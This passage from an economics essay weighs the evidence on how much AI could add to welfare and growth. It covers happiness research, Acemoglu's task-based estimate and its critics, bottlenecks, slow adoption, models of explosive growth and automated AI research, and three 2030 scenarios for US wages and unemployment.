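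The formula is more useful for comparing gains among living people, because ū cancels out when you subtract one level of welfare from another. With log utility, a person who rises from one-seventh of US consumption to the US level gains 1.9, and an American whose consumption rises tenfold gains 2.3. But the poorer person's gain takes about $34,000 a year and the American's takes $360,000, so each dollar does almost nine times as much good for the poorer person. With γ = 2, the poorer person gains 6 and the American 0.9. Russell's tenfold rise in world GDP comes from giving everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living, so much of it would go to people who are now poor. If it did, the gain in welfare would be considerably larger than the 15 or 38 percent that the formula gives for an average American.

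### New kinds of goods

The ceiling may also depend on what there is to buy. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society whose only consumer good is the horse. Its economists find, as economists do today, that welfare approaches an upper limit as consumption rises. But their limit applies only to what horses can do for people, since a middle-class person in a rich country now seems better off than anyone could be with unlimited horses and nothing else.

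In Trammell's model, the welfare from each kind of good has its own ceiling, and total welfare is the sum over all kinds. With L kinds of goods, total consumption C spread evenly over them, and γ = 2, welfare is L − L²/C. If C is 10 and L is 1, welfare is 0.9. If consumption doubles but there is still only one kind of good, welfare rises to 0.95. If the number of kinds doubles as well, it rises to 1.8. These figures are not comparable with the ones above, because zero in this model means having nothing worth consuming. Only goods that do something new count towards L. A loaf twice the usual size doesn't count, because people could already buy two loaves.

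This is a good objection to anyone who treats 17 percent as the most that AI could add. If AI leads to experiences as unlike today's as a smartphone is unlike a horse, nobody can estimate their value from what people now do with their money. Trammell finds some support for the objection in financial behaviour. People may save for a richer future because they expect it to contain better things to buy, though he notes that habit or the wish to keep up with others could explain the same behaviour. The horse example may also owe much of its force to medicine. Without vaccines, anaesthetics and antibiotics, the modern person's advantage over the owner of a million horses would be much less clear. To that extent, the example supports the value of health more than the value of new things to enjoy.

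### Income and happiness

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin observed that Americans had become much richer without reporting clearly higher average happiness. Researchers have offered two main explanations. People may get used to a higher income, or they may care about their income relative to other people's, which can't rise for everyone at once. If either explanation fully accounted for his finding, AI could multiply incomes and leave people about as happy as before.

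Most later evidence is against such a strong conclusion. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth later found no such plateau. He and Kahneman then reanalysed his data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), the resulting paper, used 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults, who were prompted on their phones, typically three times a day, to report how they felt at that moment.

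Each doubling of income went with about the same increase in average happiness, as log utility predicts, and this held well beyond $200,000. Happiness leveled off only among the least happy 15 to 20 percent, for whom income above $100,000 made little difference. The researchers suggest that money does not relieve the miseries that remain above that income, such as bereavement and depression. Among the happiest 30 percent, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it.

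All these differences are small. The correlation between happiness and the logarithm of income was 0.09. Median happiness differed by about 5 points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. At that rate, a tenfold rise in income would go with a rise of about 4 points in happiness. In Kahneman and Deaton's earlier data, a fourfold difference in income had about the same effect as a weekend, and less than a third of the effect of a headache.

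Comparisons between countries show a much stronger relationship. *Economic development and emotional well-being* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling, 2026) analysed answers from 177,948 people in 33 European countries, in four survey rounds between 2006 and 2023. Where GDP per person was twice as high, life satisfaction was 0.93 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. Emotional well-being, measured by how often in the past week people had felt happy, sad or depressed, or had enjoyed life, was 0.61 points higher. Changes within countries over time gave similar figures. At that rate, tenfold GDP per person would go with about 2 more points of emotional well-being out of 10, roughly five times the difference in the American data.

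The size of that gap is a reason for caution. Rich countries also tend to have better governments and more trust between strangers, and the association weakened when the researchers adjusted for social trust. So some of the apparent effect of income probably comes from living in a well-run society, which AI would not automatically provide. The pattern was also weak or absent in some rich countries, where it matters most for further gains. In Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom, well-being did not rise with GDP over the period, or even moved the other way. Fors Connolly and colleagues also cite a study by Easterlin and O'Connor of ten European countries from the early 1980s to 2018. It found no significant link between long-run growth and happiness, but a strong one between generous welfare programmes and happiness.

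None of these studies observed anything like advanced AI. If a country with an average life satisfaction of 7.5 became ten times richer, the European figures would imply a score of 10.6, above the scale's maximum of 10. The evidence does suggest that more income usually helps somewhat, even in rich countries, and that equal percentage increases help about equally. It gives little support to the idea that people ten times richer would be close to ten times happier.

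### Who has to gain

"The world is better off" could mean that everyone is better off, that people are better off on average, or that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers.

The first standard is too strict for almost any technology, since a new machine usually puts somebody out of a job or business. Economists therefore often use the third, known as the Kaldor-Hicks compensation test. It requires only that the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually do so. *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Distributional Weights* explains that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works similarly, by adding up what the winners would pay for a policy, subtracting what the losers would accept to put up with it, and favouring the policy if the result is positive.

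The same gain in GDP can have very different effects on welfare. Suppose that in an economy of ten people, nine each consume $20,000 a year and the tenth, who owns the machines, consumes $220,000. AI then raises total consumption by $200,000 a year, or 50 percent. The table uses log utility and Jones's calibration.

| Who receives the gain | Each of the nine | The owner | Change in average welfare |
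|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | $40,000 | $240,000 | +11.4% |
| The owner alone | $20,000 | $420,000 | +1.2% |
| The owner, while the nine lose a fifth | $16,000 | $456,000 | −2.3% |

The last case passes the compensation test because the owner, who gains $236,000, could repay the $36,000 that the other nine lose in total. But if the owner keeps the money, average welfare falls and nine people out of ten are worse off, even though the economy has grown by half. Some economists expect advanced AI to move income from workers to owners in this way.

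Compensation also costs more than the losers receive, because the taxes that fund it discourage work and investment. Suppose winners gain $100 and losers lose $80. If each dollar that reaches the losers costs the winners $1.30, full compensation would cost $104, more than the winners gained, and the test fails. *Efficient Welfare Weights* (Hendren, 2019) builds this into the test by weighting gains at each income level by what it would cost the government to give people at that level one more dollar. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) instead gives extra weight to gains for people on lower incomes, because a dollar is worth more to them.

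Average welfare, with diminishing utility built in, is probably closest to what people mean when they ask whether AI would make the world better off. It counts everyone, and it gives a billionaire's extra million dollars less weight than a thousand dollars for each of a thousand poor families. The compensation test is also useful, for judging whether a government could share the gain with nearly everyone. If AI makes the total much larger, a government could compensate the losers with a small part of the winners' gain, about 15 percent in the example before the cost of taxation. Whether it would do so depends on politics, and compensation becomes harder to secure if the people who need it have lost the bargaining power that their work used to give them.

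## The case for modest economic gains

How much a government could share out depends on how much AI adds to output, and some economists expect it to add little. Acemoglu's estimate, a rise in TFP of no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, is the best-known example. It rests on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result about small cost savings. Suppose bakeries make up 2 percent of an economy and find a way to bake the same bread for 10 percent less. The country can then produce everything it did before with 0.2 percent fewer resources. Acemoglu applies the same reasoning to tasks:

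TFP gain = share of GDP in affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu calculates the first term from two estimates. Eloundou and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the tasks AI could speed up substantially account for about 20 percent of GDP. Svanberg and colleagues estimated in 2024 that US firms would find AI worth its cost in 23 percent of the tasks that involve computer vision. Acemoglu applies that 23 percent to all the tasks in the first estimate, which gives 4.6 percent of GDP.

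Acemoglu estimates the saving on labour from two experiments. AI made analysts 40 percent more productive in one and customer service staff 14 percent more productive in the other, and he uses the average, 27 percent. Labour makes up 53.5 percent of the cost of the affected tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4 percent. A saving of 14.4 percent on 4.6 percent of GDP is 0.66 percent of GDP.

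### Ten times more from the same formula

In *AI and Growth* (2024), Aghion and Bunel used different inputs in this formula and got 6.8 percent. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator updated in November 2026, shows the inputs side by side.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
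| Share of those tasks where AI is worth its cost | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

None of Aghion and Bunel's inputs differs from Acemoglu's by more than a factor of three, but these differences multiply. For exposure, they use a study of which human abilities AI can supply, rather than which tasks it can speed up. For savings, they add an experiment in which programmers became 56 percent more productive, which Acemoglu left out because it tested too narrow a task.

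Aghion and Bunel's best objection is that using the 23 percent figure in a ten-year forecast assumes AI will get no cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues calculated that figure at the costs of the time. If costs fall by 22 percent a year, AI becomes worthwhile in about half of the exposed tasks within ten years, and if they fall by 50 percent a year, the share is about 80 percent. With the lowest and highest plausible inputs, Aghion and Bunel estimate between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points of extra growth a year.

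They also compare AI with earlier technologies. Annual growth in output per hour rose by 1.3 percentage points when Europe adopted electricity in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points when the United States adopted information technology around 2000. This is weak support for their estimate, because the dispute is over whether AI matters as much as electricity. They add that a few large firms already control the data and computing power that AI needs, and could hold back growth by keeping out competitors.

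Other economists get similar results. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD paper, estimates that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual TFP growth. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) model 65 US industries in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* and find that AI could add up to 0.9 points.

Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI would add 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth, more than doubling France's underlying rate, which they put at 0.5 percent. But if ten years of such gains raised consumption by 6.8 percent, and each person's welfare rises with the logarithm of their consumption, welfare would rise by only about 1 percent. On the same assumption, Acemoglu's estimate implies a rise of about 0.1 percent.

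### Bottlenecks

Hulten's theorem is an approximation that works for small savings. To see what happens when AI does some tasks for nothing, imagine an economy that needs many equally important tasks, all done by people. AI takes over a share *s* of them at no cost, and the workers who used to do them move to the rest. Income then rises by the factor

(1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels. The formula holds when σ is below 1, where every task is essential.

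If half the tasks become free, each remaining task has twice as many workers. If tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, output only doubles, since extra wheels are useless without engines. If σ is 0.5, people can also use more of the free tasks and less of the scarce ones. For example, a hospital with unlimited free diagnosis might need fewer hours of nursing per patient. This substitution doubles output again, so income rises fourfold.

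| Share of tasks that become free | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.3, freed workers do nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.11 times | 1.08 times | 1.02 times |
| One third | 2.25 times | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| Half | 4 times | 2.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 27 times | 2.7 times |

The tasks that AI can't do are bottlenecks, and the gains stay small while there are many of them. Even if AI did Acemoglu's 4.6 percent of tasks for free, income would rise by only about 10 percent at σ = 0.5. The same formula gives enormous gains once few bottlenecks are left. Reaching Russell's tenfold income would require AI to do 68 percent of tasks if σ is 0.5, or 80 percent if σ is 0.3.

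The most striking calculations about bottlenecks use the last column. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate that if software, about 2 percent of GDP, became infinitely productive, GDP would rise by at most 2 percent when σ is 0.5 or below. They also calculate that if AI did half of all paid work, worth a third of GDP, with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by less than a fifth when σ = 0.3.

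That second result depends heavily on what the displaced workers do next. The calculation keeps output in the remaining tasks fixed, which in effect assumes that the displaced half of the workforce produces nothing more. If they all moved to the remaining tasks, the simple formula would give a gain of nearly 80 percent, though it ignores the extra buildings and machines they would need. The lower figure may be reasonable for the first few years, because an accountant can't quickly become an electrician. Over decades it is too pessimistic, unless the displaced workers never find other work.

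### What past automation implies

Jones and Tonetti also try to measure how much automation has contributed to growth. In their model, a firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving much faster than people do. They estimate that in the US private sector since 1950, the productivity of machines has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people. They also estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened.

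They think σ is about 0.3, and the history of computers supports a value well below 1. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US private-sector income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper.

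The estimates of past automation are less reliable. No official statistics record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate the share, a measurement they call "heroic". The tool's estimate was that 33 percent of tasks were automated in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If automation was actually half as fast, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

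They then run two simulations, both with σ = 0.3. If AI continues the pattern of the whole private sector, growth is still only 2.5 percent a year in 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In that simulation, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

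Both simulations use the same σ, so the modest gains depend on automation continuing at roughly its historical pace as well as on bottlenecks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take bottlenecks, but the speed of automation matters at least as much. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a response to Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because its author expects automation to come much earlier than even the fast simulation allows.

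Some bottlenecks could last a long time. Jones and Tonetti give the examples of helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If 5 percent of tasks always need people, income can still rise far above today's level, but growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

### Slow adoption

Another argument for modest gains is that even if AI becomes very capable, the economy will take decades to make use of it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan argue that before a new capability affects the economy, companies have to build products, organisations have to change how they work, and everyone has to deal with regulation. A better model doesn't necessarily speed up any of this. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal"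 doesn't mean unimportant.

According to Aghion and Bunel, electricity brought factories large gains only about thirty years after its invention, when small motors let each machine run independently and owners could lay out the factory as an assembly line. In the early twentieth century, factories had still arranged their machines along a central shaft, as water-powered mills did.

The argument depends on three premises. The first is that there is a wide gap between what a model can do in a test and what a product does reliably at work. The second is that people set the pace of adoption, even when AI is good enough to help with it. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference report that 40 percent of US adults had used generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The third is that even AI that improves itself would follow the usual pattern. O'Reilly quotes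 Narayanan as saying it would, since inventing something faster doesn't mean people adopt it faster.

The premise about pace is the weakest. Much of the delay with electricity came from tearing out old equipment and rebuilding factories, whereas a company can often get a better AI model through a software update. An AI agent able to do a job might also be able to write the software that connects it to the company's records. A new firm that starts with AI agents has no old routines to change, so it could take customers from established firms that adapt slowly. There would still be limits in hospitals, courts and construction, where errors are dangerous and regulation is strict.

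*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a transformation can be slow and still be unlike any before it. That is right. Slow adoption reduces the gain over ten years, and so the value of getting AI sooner, but it doesn't make the eventual gain small.

Slow adoption also makes the net effect worse in the early years if it delays the benefits but not the harms. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can use a new capability without going through slow organisational change, though they think society can build up its defences. Jones (2026) similarly argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that when every link in a chain is essential, breaking one can do great damage, even though improving one does little good.

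### The evidence in 2026

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. The Federal Reserve (2026) compares surveys from late 2025, in which 18 percent of US firms used AI but 78 percent of employees worked at firms that did. The second figure is higher because large firms, which employ far more people, are more likely to use AI. About 41 percent of the labour force used generative AI.

Adoption has since grown quickly. In August 2026, the New York Fed asked firms in its region whether they had used AI in the past six months for anything beyond searching for information. Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that 61 percent of service firms had, up from 25 percent two years earlier, and 51 percent of manufacturers, up from 16 percent. But among firms that used AI, the median share of workers using it was only 17 percent in service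 firms and 7 percent in manufacturers. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) call adoption "widespread but shallow" in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, a national survey of executives.

The effects on jobs are small so far. In the New York survey, 4 percent of service firms had laid off workers because of AI, up from 1 percent a year earlier. About 15 percent had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, and 13 percent had hired more. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* describes a survey in which firms said AI saves time on routine work, but most expected little or no change in staffing over the next year. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations.

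Productivity data are harder to interpret. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) compares sectors by how much of their work AI could affect. Output per hour grows faster in the most exposed sectors, such as finance and information, than in construction or hospitality, but the trends have been fairly steady, so AI doesn't appear to have caused the difference. US productivity growth has risen in recent years, and Carollo and colleagues conclude that most of the rise began before generative AI spread. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Alex Imas instead interprets a large upward revision of the national data in March 2026 as a sign of gains from AI. The steady sector trends favour the Fed economists' view, because gains from AI should appear first where people use it most.

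### Why small effects fit both futures

A future of modest gains would look much like this, but so would the early years of a very large change. Suppose AI does 1 percent of tasks for free in the first year, 2 percent in the second and 4 percent in the third. With σ = 0.5, income is then about 2, 4 and 9 percent higher than without AI. Nobody could tell from these income figures alone whether automation was about to stop or continue. If it stops, the gain stays at 9 percent, but if the share keeps doubling, AI does 64 percent of tasks in the seventh year and income is nearly eight times what it would be without AI.

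Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation also follows practically the same path for the first 75 years whether automation is full or people must always do some tasks. Full automation eventually leads to explosive growth, while the other run ends with growth of about 0.5 percent a year.

In a paper described by Fortune (2025), Fed economists distinguish inventions like the light bulb, which raise productivity once, from those like the dynamo, which keep raising it. Both speed up productivity growth during the first wave of adoption. Investment also tends to come years before the gains, which is why Carollo and colleagues can report small effects and still think that large, lasting ones are likely.

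This reasoning would be suspect if no evidence could count against large future gains. Soto and colleagues name signs to look for, including a widening gap in productivity growth between sectors exposed to AI and other sectors. If most workers in the exposed sectors used AI heavily for several years and no gap opened, that would be strong evidence that the gains will be modest. This test has hardly begun, because in the median service firm that has adopted AI, 17 percent of workers use it.

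### How far the inputs are out of date

The main objection to these estimates is that they assume AI's abilities will stay at an early level for a decade. Acemoglu's exposure figure dates from 2023, and his savings estimates come from experiments in which chatbots of that time helped a person with one task. AI systems can now carry out long pieces of work alone. The research group METR measures the length of a task by how long it would take a human expert, and Soto and colleagues report that the length of software tasks that models complete with a 50 percent success rate has been doubling every several months. A third of GDP, the share Jones and Tonetti use for cognitive work, now seems a better guess for exposure than 20 percent. Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent probably requires AI to help with a lot of physical work as well.

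The 23 percent estimate of how often AI is worth its cost is the most out of date. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. That would cut the cost of a given result by about two-thirds annually, faster than the 50 percent annual decline that makes AI worthwhile in 80 percent of exposed tasks. More expensive memory chips offset some of this. But in the New York survey, cost was among the least common reasons firms gave for not using AI. About half of the firms without it said it didn't suit their type of work, and more than a third worried about accuracy.

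The effect of AI progress on the labour saved per task is less clear. An agent that completes a task saves far more than 27 percent of the labour if the result is good enough, but much less if someone has to check and redo it. When Epoch AI tested models on its own office work, even the best ones produced reports that staff would have rejected or revised.

If a third of tasks are exposed to AI, using it is worthwhile in 80 percent of them, and the other two inputs are Aghion and Bunel's, the formula gives a gain of about 6 percent over ten years. If the saving per task doubles to 80 percent, the gain is about 12 percent. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the same framework, with records of how people use its model Claude, to estimate 0.7 to 1.8 points of productivity growth a year. Anthropic sells Claude, and its records cover only tasks that people chose to give it, so the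 upper end deserves some suspicion. Still, progress since 2024 has made Acemoglu's figure about ten times too low as an estimate of what AI could save. It may be closer as a forecast of what firms will actually save by 2034, because adoption is still shallow.

Changing the inputs can't fix the formula's own flaws. If AI could do every task in the economy at no labour cost, the formula would give a gain of 57 percent, while the bottleneck formula would give an unlimited gain. The first formula also counts only savings on things people already produce. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* starts from Acemoglu's own list of four ways AI could raise productivity, and automating more tasks is only one of them. The executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues report that their gains come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. Aghion and Bunel call their own estimate a possible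 lower bound because it leaves out AI's help in producing new ideas, and Carollo and colleagues think AI is already speeding up research. A gain of 6 to 12 percent is a reasonable estimate of what AI could add in a decade by making existing work cheaper, but it is poor evidence about an economy in which AI does most of the work or makes many of the discoveries.

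## The case for very rapid growth

Some economists think an economy in which AI does most of the work could grow faster than any in history. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021) defines growth as "explosive" if the world economy expands by 30 percent a year. Since 1900 it has expanded by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it every 20 to 30 years. At 30 percent it would double every two to three years.

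The argument for such growth has four premises. First, AI and robots become able to do nearly all the work that people do. Second, investors can expand this workforce by building more machines, which they can't do with human workers. Third, the owners of AI reinvest much of what it produces in more AI. Fourth, AI speeds up research, so the machines keep getting better.

### Machines in place of workers

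In the textbook model of growth, which the economist Robert Solow published in 1956, output *Y* depends on technology, capital and labour:

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

Here *A* is total factor productivity, *K* is capital, *L* is labour, and *a* is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, about 0.4 in the United States. If capital doubles and the number of workers stays the same, output rises by only 32 percent, because the same people have to run twice as many machines. Economists call this diminishing returns. The cost of replacing worn-out machines still doubles, so eventually investment only maintains the existing stock, and lasting growth has to come from better technology.

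Automation raises the exponent *a*. If machines do half of what workers used to do, *a* rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and doubling the capital then raises output by 62 percent. Automation also increases the effect of better technology. A 1 percent improvement raises output by 1 percent, and saving turns the extra output into 1 percent more capital, which raises output by another *a* percent, and so on. The total increase is 1 + *a* + *a*² + … = 1/(1 − *a*) percent. The table assumes a constant workforce and productivity growth of 1 percent a year, roughly the postwar American rate.

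| Share of workers' tasks that machines take over | Extra output from doubling capital | Eventual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 1.7% |
| Half | 62% | 3.3% |
| 62% (all cognitive work) | 71% | 4.4% |
| 90% | 92% | 17% |
| All | 100% | no limit |

The economy might take many decades to reach these rates. The table also leaves out bottlenecks, because in this formula more of everything else can always make up for scarce human work. With bottlenecks, growth would eventually slow to the pace of the tasks that still need people.

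When machines do all the work, output no longer depends on human labour and is proportional to capital. Adding capital no longer brings diminishing returns, so the growth rate depends on what a machine worker costs and how much people save. Suppose a machine does the job of someone who earns $60,000 a year, other equipment is as productive as today, 5 percent of all capital wears out each year, and people save a quarter of output. If the machine costs $115,000, the economy grows by about 2 percent a year, no faster than now. At $40,000 it grows by about 8 percent, and at $8,000 by about 30 percent. Full automation therefore produces explosive growth only if machine workers are also cheap, and growth keeps accelerating as long as their price keeps falling.

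Saving matters just as much. If the machine costs $40,000 and people save a tenth of output instead of a quarter, growth falls from 8 percent to less than 1 percent. In the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde's model of automation, annual growth is 11.7 or 2.2 percent, depending on how saving responds, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026). Saving could rise because returns are high, or fall because people expect to be much richer soon.

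Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that an AI workforce would restore increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input more than doubles output. For most of history, more food meant more people, and more people had more ideas, some of which produced more food. The loop broke when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. With AI, extra output could again produce extra workers. Erdil and Besiroglu also expect the switch to machines to cause a burst of output itself, if it happens quickly. They consider nine counterarguments, including regulation, bottlenecks and problems with alignment, and conclude that these don't decisively rule out explosive growth.

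*The limits to explosive growth*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the work of Davidson and of Erdil and Besiroglu useful as thought experiments but limited in method. It adds that even poor countries catching up with rich ones have never doubled their economies every two to three years.

### Research that feeds on itself

AI could also raise growth by automating research, even while people still do most other work. Take research on AI software. A simple equation for its progress is

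growth rate of S = c × R / S^β

where *S* is the quality of the software, *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The number β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. While people do the research, *R* can grow only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does all of it, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *S*, and the growth rate of *S* is proportional to S^(1−β).

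If β is below 1, progress accelerates. With β at 0.5 and a first doubling that takes 12 months, the second takes 8.5 months, the third takes 6, and infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months. If β is 1.5, the second doubling takes 17 months and the third takes 24, so progress slows. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, examines when such a loop leads to a singularity, a point at which the equations give infinite output within a finite time. Real output can't become infinite, so the equations must fail before then, but growth could be extremely fast for a while before they do.

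Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which implies a β below 1 and favors acceleration. AI could also create two feedback loops through chips, by helping to design better ones and to produce more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the probability that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production.

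However, the historical data come from years in which research effort grew much more slowly than it would after automation. A million AI researchers working for a day may achieve much less than a thousand working for a thousand days, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* discusses how this could delay the explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the return to research under such conditions as something nobody has yet measured.

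*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects these loops to the rest of the economy. In its model, progress in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research and more computers. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Whether they are depends on labour's share of income, how fast ideas become harder to find in each field, and how much of the work machines do in each part of the economy.

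Surprisingly little automation could make growth explosive. In a model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, summarized in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, automating 8 percent of tasks everywhere doubles the long-run growth rate, and automating 13 percent makes growth explosive. Automating a task in hardware research counts about ten times as much as automating one in making final goods, because returns diminish much more slowly in hardware. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere, and the economy reaches a singularity within six years.

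Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that these figures leave out bottlenecks. They accept Jones and Tonetti's argument that growth from AI would trail off if tasks that only people can do held everything else back, but they argue that growth can still explode if machines take over new tasks fast enough. They also warn that an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to reach very high growth. So the 13 percent figure is a poor guide to when growth would become very rapid, although it shows that explosive growth doesn't strictly require AI to do nearly everything.

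### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anton Korinek and colleagues model the US economy to 2030, including bottlenecks but leaving out most of the research loop. Korinek also worked with Davidson on the explosive growth model, so the two papers differ in their assumptions rather than in their authors' schools of thought.

The model splits work into tasks, and each task into single pieces of work, such as reviewing one contract. A person or a machine does each piece, and the elasticity of substitution between pieces is 0.5. In the model, AI affects only cognitive jobs, such as management, sales and office work, which make up 62 percent of employment. Every scenario starts from estimates for mid-2026.

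| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work that AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

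Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of human work done with AI, which is 1.4 percent in mid-2026 and 4, 12 or 30 percent in 2030, depending on the scenario. Two other inputs determine how easily displaced workers find other jobs. Changing occupation is hardest in the extreme scenario. The scenarios have no probabilities attached and are explicitly not predictions.

| Result in 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
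|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | – | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
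| Wage in other jobs | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. GDP rises much more than productivity because investors respond to AI by buying more machines. In the substantial scenario, productivity accounts for about 3 percentage points of the 8.3 percent gain in GDP, and extra capital accounts for most of the rest.

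In the extreme scenario, workers' share of income falls by a quarter while the economy grows by a third, so their total pay is about what it would have been without AI. Income from capital is 81 percent higher. Builders, electricians and others outside cognitive work do well because their work becomes relatively scarce. Cognitive workers lose 31 percent of their total pay through lower wages and fewer jobs. The government could make up their loss by transferring about 9 percent of GDP to them, close to what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together, and everyone else would still be more than 20 percent better off. According to the paper, no government has ever made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

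How fast wages adjust determines whether cognitive workers lose wages or jobs. If their wages adjust at once in the extreme scenario, they end up 42 percent lower than they would have been without AI, and only 2.6 percent of these workers are unemployed. If wages adjust very slowly, they are nearly 3 percent higher than they would have been without AI, but 24 percent of these workers are unemployed.

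The scenarios require investors to supply extra capital worth about two years of GDP in less than four years. This is because the capital stock becomes 56 percent larger and, by the paper's figures, US capital is worth about 3.5 years of output. Korinek and colleagues concede that they assume more new capital than saving at historical rates would provide. They argue that much of it would be computing equipment, which companies can finance around the world and build in a year or two.

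They therefore also test what happens if capital is scarcer. In the main runs, the capital stock rises by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in its rental price. If it rises by only 1 percent, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario falls from 32 to 21 percent, and the average wage is 9 percent lower than without AI instead of 10 percent higher. In the substantial scenario, the GDP gain falls to 6.4 percent and the average wage is 1.6 percent lower than without AI. Wages are lower because workers have less equipment, while its owners can charge more for it. With unlimited capital at a constant price, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario is 43 percent and wages are 30 percent higher than without AI.

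Workers could lose income even without spectacular growth. If AI does as much work as in the substantial scenario, but replaces workers 90 percent of the time and creates no new tasks for them, and capital is scarce, GDP still rises by 7.2 percent, while workers' total income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. Fully compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the economy's gain, leaving little to make anyone else better off.

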